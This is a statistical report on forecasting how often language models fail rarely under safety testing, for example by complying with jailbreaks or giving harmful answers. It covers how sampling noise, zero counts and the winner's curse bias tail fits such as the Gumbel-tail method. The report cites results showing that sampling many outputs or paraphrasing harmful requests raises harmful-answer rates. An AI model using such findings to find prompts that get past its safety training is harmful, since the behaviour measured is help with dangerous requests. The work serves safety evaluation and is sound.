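# Sampling noise in estimates of very small per-input failure probabilities, and the bias it puts into fitted tails

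## Per-input failure probabilities and how a tail is fitted to them

A language model can give different answers to the same input because it picks each word at random from a probability distribution. A model that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may comply on the next attempt. Developers who want to predict before release how often this will happen must estimate probabilities too small to observe directly. One approach is to measure the failure probability of each input in a test set, fit a curve to the largest of these probabilities, and extend the curve to the far greater number of inputs that users will send. The measurements usually come from a limited number of sampled outputs, so they contain random errors, which affect the curve and the forecast in ways that depend on what evaluators measure and which curve they fit.

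### The gap in scale

Safety test sets hold hundreds or thousands of inputs, while a widely used model answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a forecasting method to address this mismatch. Anthropic's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of attempts but works after a million. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a similar case in which only one prompt in 100 million usually gets a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will most likely include no such prompt, but ten billion deployed prompts will include about a hundred.

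A failure can also be rare among a model's answers to a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) states more generally that direct evaluation lacks the statistical resolution to estimate such small probabilities precisely.

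### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability, p, as the probability that one output sampled for a fixed input shows the target behaviour. Each output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but p is continuous, so two jailbreaks that both failed in testing can still have values of p that differ a thousandfold.

Some related work studies random inputs with no randomness in the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), for example, estimates how often a random input makes one particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice. With p, the input stays fixed and the output varies, and the tail appears when evaluators compare p across many inputs.

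Suppose m evaluation inputs and n deployment inputs are drawn from the same distribution, with n much larger than m. Jones and colleagues define Q_p(n) as the value of p that one input in n reaches or exceeds. For n = 100 this is the 99th percentile of p, and for n = 10,000 it is the 99.99th. We can estimate quantiles up to roughly Q_p(m) directly from the evaluation inputs, but must extrapolate from there to Q_p(n).

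They derive three forecasts from this quantile curve. The worst-query risk is the largest p among the n deployment inputs. They forecast it as Q_p(n), which is a fixed number, although the largest p is random. Angell and colleagues write the chance that the largest p among n inputs exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of inputs with p at or below τ. Setting τ = Q_p(n) gives 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% (own calculation), so the largest p would exceed the forecast in most deployments even if Q_p(n) were known exactly.

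The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs that routinely trigger the behaviour, meaning those whose p exceeds a chosen threshold τ, such as 0.5. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues find the n′ at which Q_p(n′) equals τ and report 1/n′.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model produces one output for each of the n inputs:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

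Aggregate risk can be high even when every p is tiny. If 300,000 inputs all have p = 0.00001, the aggregate risk is 95%, although the worst-query risk is 0.00001 and the behaviour frequency at τ = 0.5 is zero (own calculation). Because inputs with middling p also contribute to aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate it. They draw n random percentiles, look up p in the test data for percentiles below 1 − 1/m, and use the fitted tail above that.

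### Extreme value theory and the tail index

Extending a curve beyond the data requires a reason to expect a particular shape, and extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides one. Its basic result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the distribution of the largest of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. The families are distinguished by the extreme-value index, γ. When γ is above zero, the underlying distribution has a heavy tail that falls off as a power. When γ is zero, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, and the tails that lead to it include the exponential, the normal and the log-normal. When γ is below zero, the values have a finite upper bound. The limit doesn't depend on most of the detail of the original distribution, so evaluators can hope to describe a tail with two or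 three fitted numbers.

The survival function S(t) is the share of inputs whose value exceeds t. In the heavy-tailed case it falls approximately as t to the power −α, where α = 1/γ is the tail index. (*Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) uses "tail index" for γ instead.) If one input in 1,000 has p above 0.001, then one in 10,000 has p above 0.01 when α = 1, but only one in 100,000 does when α = 2. Similarly, a hundredfold increase in the number of inputs raises the largest p a hundredfold when α = 1 and tenfold when α = 2. A larger α therefore means a lighter, steeper tail and a lower forecast of the largest p.

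The usual way to estimate the index is the Hill estimator. Sort the values from the largest down, X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ …, keep the r largest, and average their log distance from the next one:

γ̂ = (1/r) · [ log(X₍₁₎/X₍ᵣ₊₁₎) + … + log(X₍ᵣ₎/X₍ᵣ₊₁₎) ]

The estimate of α is 1/γ̂. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) notes that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate when values above a threshold follow an exact power law (a Pareto distribution). Lederer and colleagues give the standard deviation of γ̂ in that ideal case as γ/√r, which is about 32% of γ when r = 10. Raising r reduces this error but brings in less extreme values, which may not follow the power law, and choosing r is a long-standing problem in the field. The estimator also gives a positive γ̂ whatever the data, so a Hill estimate is not evidence that the tail is a power law. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*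 (2020) illustrates this with a log-normal distribution, whose true γ is zero.

As an example (own calculation), let the four largest p among m = 1,000 inputs be 0.08, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and take r = 3. The ratios of the top three values to the fourth are 16, 4 and 2. Their natural logs average 1.62, so γ̂ = 1.62 and α̂ = 1/γ̂ = 0.62. The Weissman estimator, the standard way to extend such a fit, estimates the value that one input in n exceeds as X₍ᵣ₊₁₎ · (rn/m)^γ̂. For n = 10,000, this gives 0.005 × 30^1.62, or about 1.2.

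A probability p cannot exceed 1, so a power law in p can hold only over a middle range of values. Forecasts of worst cases tend to fall outside that range just when the results begin to matter.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the scale before they fit anything. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Transform each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and runs over the whole number line, so any value of ψ corresponds to a valid probability. For p = 0.0001 it is −2.22, for p = 0.5 it is 0.37.
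2. Sort the scores and estimate the survival function at the i-th largest from its rank. Schwarzer and Niekum, who reconstructed this detail from a published plot, use i/(m + 1).
3. Take the ten largest scores (r = 10) and regress log S on ψ by ordinary least squares, which gives a line log S = aψ + b with a negative slope a.
4. Extend the line to log S = −log n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
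5. Transform back, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), to obtain Q_p(n).

A straight line in ψ amounts to a power law in −log p. By definition −log p = e^(−ψ), and putting in the score from the fourth step gives

−log Q_p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

With a negative, −log Q_p(n) shrinks as n to the power −1/|a|. It approaches zero without reaching it, so Q_p(n) approaches 1 from below.

Suppose that m = 999, the ten largest scores lie exactly on a line, and p is 0.001 for the first input and 0.0001 for the tenth. Their estimated survival values are then 1/1,000 and 1/100. The slope a is about −8, so −log p falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in n. The table below extends this line and, for comparison, a normal distribution for ψ and a power law in p itself (here with α = 1), both fitted to the same two points. All entries are this report's own calculations.

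| Inputs n | Line in ψ | Normal distribution of ψ | Power law in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0043 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 10 |

The three curves agree on the data they were fitted to, but one order of magnitude beyond it their forecasts differ by a factor of about two. At a million inputs, the forecasts range from 0.025 to 1.

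The line in ψ is more similar to the power law than the table suggests, because near any given p it behaves like a power law with tail index |a|/(−log p). In the example, this local index is about 1.2 at p = 0.001 and 3.5 at p = 0.1 (own calculation), so the tail steepens as p grows. Because of the local similarity, results about the Hill estimator can be applied to the Gumbel-tail method, at least roughly and over a narrow range of p.

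One reason to expect log S to be linear in ψ is that a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has log S ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β far out in its tail. The other is an analogy with training. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, which is a −log p, falls as a power law in the computation spent on training. Jones and colleagues suggest that picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, and that −log p might fall in the same way with n. This motivates a linear fit but does not prove that log S is linear.

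The theorem is also weaker than the method needs. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family of tails, but its log survival function bends downward, so a line through ten points is a good approximation only near those points. Schwarzer and Niekum state that log S must stay nearly linear out to the deployment scale, and that the test set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. If a dangerous kind of input is common enough to occur among n deployment inputs but too rare to occur among m test inputs, the line is fitted only to the other inputs and the forecast is too low.

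They also found a bias that exists even when every p is exact. On a perfectly straight tail, with r = 10 and n = 100m, the average forecast equals the top score expected from about 4.6n inputs. The forecast is too high partly because the rank formula treats the top scores as somewhat less rare than they are on average. The direction of the regression also contributes, because regressing log S on ψ and then solving for ψ gives a line that rises faster with rarity than regressing ψ on log S would. Any effect of sampling noise is in addition to this bias.

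### The log-normal alternative

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues use all m inputs and treat ψ as normally distributed, which is the same as treating −log p as log-normal. This method calculates the expected maximum of n draws from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The estimates are steadier than those from a line through ten points, but they depend mostly on ordinary inputs, which may provide little information about the extremes. In the experiments with exact probabilities, this method underestimated the worst-query risk much more often than the Gumbel-tail method did. It also needs a finite score for every input, but an input with no observed failure has p-hat = 0 and therefore a score of minus infinity.

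### Exact and sampled probabilities

So far p has appeared as a known number. Evaluators have two ways to get it, and they measure somewhat different things.

The first method is to choose a target text and compute its probability directly from the model. This is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token, all of which can be computed in one pass. Jones and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments on misuse, with one short sentence of hazardous information per topic as the target. In a variant, they used the probability of a single informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. This gives larger values of p, but it assumes that an attacker can write the opening of the model's answer.

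These numbers have no sampling noise, but each is the probability of one wording. A model can give away the same information in many other wordings, so the number is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. In a multiple-choice test, which Jones and colleagues used for power-seeking and similar traits, choosing the answer is the behaviour, so the probability covers all of it. With open-ended answers, it can miss cases. Schwarzer and Niekum scored a password-guarding model by the exact probability that its first token was the password, then checked a 4-billion-parameter model by sampling 8,064 longer answers. The password appeared in 388 of them, and in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token.

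The second way is plain Monte Carlo, which means sampling k outputs for each input, counting the number S that show the behaviour, and using p-hat = S/k. It applies to any behaviour that a person or a program can recognise in a finished output, whatever the wording. The person or program can make mistakes, and drawing more samples does not remove the resulting error. Angell and colleagues, who use language models as judges, list the judges' mistakes as a source of error. Jones and colleagues used a cruder test in their sampled experiment, counting any output that contained a topic-specific keyword.

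The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each of 10,000 inputs, or a million outputs in total, whereas the exact method needs 10,000 passes. For topics on which fewer than ten inputs had shown any failure, they increased the number of outputs per input to 500.

Even then the estimates are coarse. The standard deviation of p-hat is √(p(1 − p)/k), which for p = 0.01 and k = 100 is about 0.01, as large as p itself (own calculation). In the Gumbel-tail fit this error enters through ψ, which the regression treats as exact.

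## Zero counts and the detection floor

An input with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 100 outputs. Its estimated probability is then zero, the same as for an input a million times less likely to fail. The Gumbel-tail method cannot use this estimate directly, because log 0 is minus infinity, which makes the score ψ minus infinity too. Evaluators have to decide how to handle these inputs before fitting the tail, and their choice can change the forecast more than tenfold.

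### The binomial model

If the k outputs for an input are independent, the number of failures S among them follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly s failures is

P(S = s) = k! / (s! (k − s)!) · p^s · (1 − p)^(k − s)

The mean of S is kp and its variance is kp(1 − p), so p-hat = S/k is correct on average. Dividing its standard deviation by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(kp)), which is about 1/√(kp) when p is small. Accuracy therefore depends on kp, the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires kp = 100, or a million outputs for an input with p = 0.0001.

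The chance of seeing no failures (s = 0) is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−kp) for small p. The smallest estimate above zero is 1/k, the detection floor. If p is above zero but below the floor, no single estimate can equal p, because p-hat is either zero or at least 1/k. An input with p = 0.5/k gets an estimate of zero about 61% of the time. In the other 39% of cases, the estimates average 1.27/k, about two and a half times the true value (own calculation).

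### The rule of three

Observing zero failures in k samples puts an upper limit on p. The largest p compatible with no failures at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.05, or k · log(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is about 3/k. This gives 0.03 for k = 100 and 0.0003 for k = 10,000, close to the exact limits of 0.0295 and 0.0002995.

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for small safety trials, because 95% is not always the right confidence level. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

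Drug companies use the rule of three when a trial shows no case of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a paradox when they also use it to assign frequencies to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. The rule can give an effect that nobody saw in the trial a higher frequency than its true one, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. Evaluators who entered 3/k for every zero in a test set would make the same mistake.

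The limit also applies to one input at a time. If 1,000 inputs all had p = 0.03, about 48 of them would show no failure in 100 outputs. A 95% confidence limit that holds for all 1,000 inputs at once is 0.094 instead of 0.03 (own calculation). This matters for worst cases, because the riskiest of several hundred inputs with zero counts may have shown no failures only by chance.

### Ten thousand outputs per request

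Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, and their results show how many zero counts remain after 10,000 answers per request. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A judge model scored every answer between 0 and 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also took one greedy answer per request, choosing the most likely token at every step.

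| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 | No harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

Some of the increase comes from the difference between greedy and random decoding, not from the number of answers. Even with 10,000 outputs each, most requests to Phi-4 and Olmo still have a count of zero in the last column. For each of these requests, the rule of three establishes only that p is probably below 0.0003.

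Few evaluators can generate 10,000 outputs per input. Angell and colleagues also recorded the results of 100 outputs per request on a subset of 100 requests. At least one output was harmful for 17 requests with Qwen2.5-7B, 11 with Llama-3.1-8B and only 5 with Phi-4. A fit to the ten largest values requires ten nonzero values, so it would have had barely enough data for Llama-3.1-8B and half of what it required for Phi-4.

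The share of inputs with non-zero counts depends on k as well as on the model, so changing k can reverse the ranking of two models. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples reached about 1,000 per request, and more after that. A request with a zero count in one wording can also have a non-zero count in another. When Angell and colleagues replaced each request in the subset with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, none of which used a jailbreak, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 outputs rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

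Estimates for inputs that do show failures can also have large errors. Ten failures in 10,000 outputs give an estimate of 0.001 for p, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018 (own calculation). The paper prints the upper end as 0.00018, which must be a misprint because it is below the estimate.

### Censoring and random detection

Most of the large statistical literature on values below a detection limit concerns chemical measurements. A laboratory instrument cannot distinguish a very low concentration from background noise, so the laboratory reports "below the limit". The true value is then left-censored, meaning it is known only to lie between zero and the limit. A count of S = 0 does not imply that p < 1/k, because it can also occur when p is 1/k or more, so the same methods do not directly apply.

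Chik, Schmidt and Emelko (2018), in *Learning Something From Nothing*, explain why a zero count of microbes in water should not be treated as a result below a detection limit, and their argument also applies to counts of failures. A litre of water with 50 nanograms of lead contains more than 10¹⁴ lead atoms, so random variation in how many end up in the sample is negligible, and the instrument sets the detection limit. But a litre of water may contain only two bacteria, or none. A count of zero in a known volume is an ordinary observation with the same kind of random error as a count of two, and no fixed concentration separates the samples that give zero from those that don't.

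Laboratories have measured this directly with DNA. In *Real-Time PCR Assay for the Detection and Quantification of Roe Deer*, they tested samples diluted to a few copies of a deer gene, or to less than one on average, with 84 tests at each dilution. The table compares their results with the formula 1 − e^(−kp), where kp is now the expected number of copies instead of failures.

| Expected number, kp | Calculated chance of at least one | Positive tests for deer DNA |
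|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 63% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 86% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100% |

The measured rates at 0.5 and 1 copies are somewhat higher than calculated, but detection rises gradually, with no step at one copy. *Use and Misuse of Cq in qPCR Data Analysis and Reporting* therefore puts the detection limit at three copies, the number needed for a positive result in at least 95% of tests. This is the rule of three in reverse. An input's p must reach about 3/k before a test of k outputs will reliably show a failure, although inputs with p well below 1/k often show one too.

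In mass spectrometry, the chance of detecting a protein also rises gradually with the amount present. Li and Smyth (2023), in *Neither random nor censored*, had to estimate this curve from data. For sampled outputs, the binomial model gives the detection curve exactly, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

Chik and colleagues calculated what one can infer from a single count if all concentrations were equally plausible beforehand. After a count of zero, there is a 37% chance that the true concentration exceeds the supposed detection limit of one organism per sample. After a count of two, there is still an 8% chance that it is below that limit.

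Those figures depend on all values of p being equally plausible, but failure probabilities across a test set usually include many tiny values and few large ones. If they follow a power law with α = 1, starting at 0.01/k, only 0.16% of the inputs with zero failures have p above 1/k. The larger error is among the inputs that did fail. Only 1% of all inputs have p above 1/k, but 5% show at least one failure, and about five in six of those have a true p below the floor (own calculation). This happens because there are so many inputs below the floor that the few that fail by chance outnumber all the inputs above it. A method that treats 1/k as a sharp limit would therefore overestimate the share of inputs above it fivefold.

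Random detection also changes the order of the inputs. With counts, there is about a 5% chance that an input with p = 2/k shows no failures while one with p = 0.5/k shows at least one (own calculation). A sharp detection limit would always rank values above it higher than values below it.

Failures are even harder to detect when the judge misses some of them. Chik and colleagues treat the equivalent problem in water testing, where a laboratory may lose some of the organisms while processing a sample. For a one-litre sample to have only a 1% chance of a zero count, the water must contain 4.6 organisms per litre if the laboratory finds all of them, 11.5 if it finds 40%, and 32.5 if the share it finds varies between samples around an average of 40%. By the same reasoning, a judge that detects 40% of failures raises the rule-of-three limit from 3/k to 7.5/k (own calculation), and a judge whose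 accuracy varies between inputs raises it more.

Chik and colleagues recommend that laboratories always report the raw count and the sample size. Evaluators have the same reason to record S and k, since an estimate of 0.01 could come from one failure in 100 outputs or 100 in 10,000. When S is zero, k is the only information about how small p might be.

### Dropping the zeros

The simplest treatment is to drop inputs with no failures. Its effect depends on whether evaluators also drop them from m, the number of inputs they use to calculate survival probabilities.

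Dropping the zeros does not change a fit on the ten largest estimates, provided that at least ten inputs have failed and m still counts every input. The method needs only the ten scores and their ranks. An input with a zero ranks below all ten whatever its true p, so replacing the zero with any value at or below the tenth would give the same line. The ten estimates still contain sampling error.

If m counts only the m₊ inputs with at least one failure, every survival probability is too high by a factor of m/m₊. For Olmo-3-7B, with about 56 non-zero requests out of 313, the factor would be 5.6. On the logarithmic scale, the fitted line moves up by log(m/m₊) and its slope stays the same:

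log S = aψ + b + log(m/m₊)

Solving for log S = −log n now gives n inputs the forecast that is correct for n · m/m₊ inputs. In the earlier example of 999 inputs, the line in ψ gave a worst-query risk of 0.0056 for 10,000 inputs. If only 99 of the 999 had failed and the evaluators left out the other 900, the forecast for 10,000 inputs would be 0.021, which is the correct forecast for 100,000. The forecast behaviour frequency would be ten times too high at every threshold (own calculation; with the rank formula i/(m + 1), the factor is exactly 1,000/100).

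Deleting measurements below the detection limit is a well-known source of bias in chemistry. *First Total Diet Study of Aflatoxins in Singapore*, in which 96% of food samples were below the limit, rejects deletion because it overestimates the risk. *Analyzing lognormal data* explains that deletion removes only the smallest values and so raises the average. Evaluators who delete inputs with zero counts can correct the bias exactly by multiplying the fitted survival probabilities by m₊/m.

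### Substitutes for zero

When fewer than ten inputs have failed, a ten-point fit needs scores for some inputs with zero observed failures. Jones and colleagues avoided this in their sampled experiment by drawing more outputs. Chemists commonly replace values below the detection limit with the limit or half of it, and *Analyzing lognormal data* suggests the limit divided by √2. A related method adds a small number, called a pseudo-count, to every count so that its logarithm exists.

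Suppose 99 inputs receive 100 outputs each. Five inputs fail 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the other 94 never fail. The table gives the Gumbel-tail forecasts under six treatments (own calculations). The first four treatments complete the top ten with five zero-count inputs, and the last two fit the line to only the five non-zero inputs.

| Treatment of zeros | Forecast share of inputs with p above 0.5 | Forecast worst-query risk, n = 10,000 |
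|---|---|---|
| Set to the floor, 0.01 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.61 |
| Set to half the floor, 0.005 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.71 |
| Set to 0.000001 | 1 in 160 | 0.99 |
| Pseudo-count, (S + 0.5)/(k + 1) for all inputs | 1 in 1,400 | 0.74 |
| Dropped, m = 99 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.72 |
| Dropped, m = 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 |

The forecast frequencies range from 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 100, although the data are the same in every row. Replacing the floor with a smaller value, one in a million, raises the forecast frequency 22-fold, even though it looks like a more faithful way to write "almost never". The ranks fix the survival probabilities, so a lower substitute only spreads the points out along the ψ axis. This makes the line flatter, and a flatter line reaches high values of p sooner.

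Setting every non-detect to zero and then to the detection limit gives lower and upper bounds for an average, but not for an extrapolated tail. The Singapore study takes this common precaution when it calculates exposure, and reports both bounds. In a tail extrapolation, zero gives no finite score, and among the positive substitutes in the table, the highest gives the lowest forecast.

Pseudo-counts raise the same difficulty. *Statistical normalization methods in microbiome data with application to microbiome cancer research* objects that nobody agrees on which number to add and that results are sensitive to it after a log transformation. It also objects that a pseudo-count treats every zero as the result of too little sampling, when some microbes are simply absent. This second objection applies less to language models, because at temperature 1.0 every sequence of tokens has some probability,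 and a true zero requires a sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens. But no single substitute can represent zeros with very different underlying probabilities, such as p = 0.0001 and the 5 × 10⁻¹² that Angell and colleagues estimated for one request to Phi-4 using importance sampling.

A pseudo-count also changes the estimates for inputs that did fail. In the example, one failure in 100 gives an estimate of 0.0149 instead of 0.01, and ten failures give 0.104 instead of 0.1. The low scores move up more than the high ones, which makes a line through the non-zero inputs steeper. When the line is fitted to only the five non-zero inputs, with m = 99, the pseudo-count lowers the forecast frequency from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 2,300 (own calculation).

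Substitutes that depend on k can also create false differences between models. *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins* found a long decline in mercury, but 86.4% of the records were below the detection limit, and the database had stored the limit as the measured value. The decline may therefore reflect a change in detection practice. Likewise, if a developer tests one model with 100 outputs per input and its successor with 500, a substitute tied to 1/k will fall even if the models behave identically.

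### Fits that use all inputs

The log-normal method needs a score for every input, so zeros affect it no matter how many inputs have failed. Jones and colleagues could not apply it in their sampled experiment because too many inputs had probabilities too small for their sampling to capture.

According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, dropping or substituting values below the limit does little harm when there are few of them and the limit is small compared with most of the measurements. Tests of rare failures meet neither condition. Suppose k = 10,000, 80% of inputs are zeros, and the scores of the rest have a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The log-normal forecast of the worst-query risk among 10,000 inputs is 0.020 with zeros set to the floor, 0.024 at half the floor, 0.047 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.15 at 10⁻¹². Dropping the zeros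 gives 0.10 (own calculations). A lower substitute reduces the mean score but increases the standard deviation, and the change in standard deviation has the larger effect on a forecast this far into the tail. When zeros make up more than about 94% of the inputs, the change in the mean has the larger effect, so a lower substitute reduces the forecast.

A censored likelihood includes the zeros without assigning them values. It uses the probability density at the estimate for each non-zero input, and the total probability below the limit for each zero. The fitted mean and standard deviation are those that maximise the product of these terms. With chemical data this is generally better than substitution, which, as the autism article notes, always ignores the uncertainty in the values below the limit. In a fit to the top ten, a censored likelihood has almost no advantage over dropping the zeros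 and keeping m, because the only information a zero adds is that the input ranks lower.

*Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* describes the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which assumes no particular distribution, and warns that it performs poorly when more than half of the values are non-detects or fewer than eight are detected. When all inputs have the same k, the estimator reduces to the share of inputs above each level, with the zeros included in m. It therefore gives no information about the shape of the distribution below the floor.

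For sampled outputs, both methods still assume a sharp limit. In the power-law example above, they would estimate that 5% of inputs have a failure probability above 1/k, when the true share is 1%. A likelihood based on the counts themselves needs no limit. Each zero count contributes the average of (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

Zero estimates don't need to be replaced when computing an average. Because p-hat is correct on average, the mean of all m estimates, including the zeros, is an unbiased estimate of the mean p. Multiplying it by n gives an estimate of the expected number of failures in a deployment with one output per input. When that expected number is well below one, it is close to the aggregate risk.

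## How sampling noise changes the slope and level of the upper tail

Even when evaluators handle the zeros correctly, random errors in the ten largest estimates can make the forecast too high or too low. When inputs barely differ in p, most of the spread among the estimates is noise, and a fit to the largest estimates produces a tail that the true values of p don't have. When a few inputs have a much larger p than the rest, noise inflates the smaller of the top ten estimates more than the larger ones, so the fitted tail is too steep and the forecast of extreme cases is too low.

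### Identical inputs

Suppose that 1,000 inputs all have p = 0.01 and evaluators sample 100 outputs for each. The worst-query risk is then 0.01 for any number of deployment inputs. The binomial formula gives the number of inputs expected to reach each estimate (own calculation):

| Failures in 100 | Estimated probability | Inputs with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 79 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 18.4 |
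| 5 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

About 18 inputs have a measured failure rate of 0.04 or more, and about three have a rate of 0.05 or more. From 0.04 to 0.05, the elicitation score ψ rises from −1.169 to −1.097 and log S falls from −4.00 to −5.67, so a line through the two points has a slope of about −23. For a million deployment inputs, log S = −13.8. Extending the line to that level gives a forecast of ψ = −0.75, or p = 0.12, which is twelve times the true value.

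It is also higher than any estimate the evaluators would likely see. If they sampled 100 outputs for each of a million such inputs, the largest estimate would be 0.08 or 0.09 about 93% of the time (own calculation). The straight line does not follow the binomial log survival function, which bends downward in ψ.

Testing more inputs hardly helps, because the largest chance overestimate among 100,000 inputs is larger than among 1,000. A line through the shares at 0.06 and 0.07, roughly where the top ten of 100,000 would lie, still forecasts 0.09 for a million inputs. Sampling more outputs per input does help: with k = 10,000, the top ten estimates from 1,000 inputs run from about 0.0123 to 0.0131, and the forecast for a million falls to about 0.016 (own calculations).

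### The winner's curse

In this example, the 18 inputs with four or more failures are no riskier than the others. If evaluators sampled another 100 outputs for each, they would see one failure per input on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The largest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high.

The problem is well known in genetics, where researchers test many DNA variants and report the ones with the strongest apparent effects. *SumVg* explains that the most extreme results may have been "lucky". *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* notes that the bias arises when researchers use the same sample to select a variant and measure its effect, unless the test is certain to detect every real effect. In simulations, *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* found that the overestimate grew as the power to detect an effect fell. Fitting a tail to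 the ten largest estimates also uses the same outputs to select and measure, and k determines the power.

The size of the bias depends on how much the inputs' true failure probabilities differ. The table compares three distributions of p, each with 100 outputs per input. The power law is the one in the next example. The figures for the exponential distribution and the power law use the Poisson approximation to the binomial, which is close when p is small (own calculations).

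| True distribution of p | Share of the variance of p-hat due to sampling | Average p of inputs with exactly 5 failures | Inputs with p-hat of 0.05 or more | Inputs with p above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.34% | none |
| Exponential, mean 0.01 | 50% | 0.03 | 3.1% | 0.67% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.25% | 0.20% |

Five failures in 100 give the same estimate, 0.05, in every row, but the true average ranges from 0.01 to 0.04. For a power law, the average p among inputs with exactly s failures is (s − α)/k, provided that s is greater than α. This is because each value of p is weighted by how common it is times how likely it is to produce s failures, and that product has the shape of a gamma distribution with this mean. With α = 1, luck therefore adds one failure on average, so the true average is half the estimate when s = 2 but only 10% below it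 when s = 10.

### A heavy tail

Now suppose the share of inputs with p above t is 0.0001/t, a power law with α = 1. One input in 200 has p above 0.02, one in 1,000 has p above 0.1 and one in 5,000 has p above 0.5. Evaluators again sample 100 outputs for each input.

To find the distribution of the estimates, write λ = kp for the expected number of failures. The share of inputs with λ above u is then 0.01/u. With the Poisson approximation, the chance that an input shows at least s failures is the integral of u^(s−1) e^(−u)/(s − 1)! from 0 to λ. Averaging this over all inputs gives

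share with at least s failures = ∫ (share with λ > u) · u^(s−1) e^(−u)/(s − 1)! du

For the share 0.01/u, the integral gives an estimated share of 0.01/(s − 1) when s is 2 or more. The true share of inputs with p above s/k is 0.01/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of s/(s − 1). This factor is 2 at an estimated failure probability of 0.02 and 1.11 at 0.1.

The excess is larger at the lower end, so the estimates fall off faster than the true values. Between 0.02 and 0.1, the share of estimates falls by a factor of 9, compared with a factor of 5 for the true share. The fitted tail index is therefore log 9/log 5 = 1.37 instead of 1. Extending this power law from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a share of 0.00012, or one input in 8,100, compared with a true share of 0.0002, or one in 5,000 (own calculation).

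The sign of the error depends on how far the evaluators extend the fit. The fitted curve overestimates the number of inputs below about p = 0.13 and underestimates it above that. A check against a slightly larger test set could therefore show an overestimate even when the forecast at deployment scale is an underestimate.

The Gumbel-tail method has the same problem, and it also fits a different curve. For 1,000 inputs, the top ten true values run from about 0.01 to 0.09, and the top ten estimates from about 0.02 to 0.1. A line in ψ through the ends of the true range forecasts that one input in 61,000 has p above 0.5. A line through the ends of the estimated range forecasts one in 130,000, so sampling noise roughly halves the forecast (own calculation). Both forecasts are far below the true frequency because a line in ψ steepens as p grows and this power law doesn't.

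Other values of α only require a more general integral. If the share of inputs with λ above u is c · u^(−α), then

share with at least s failures = c · Γ(s − α)/Γ(s)

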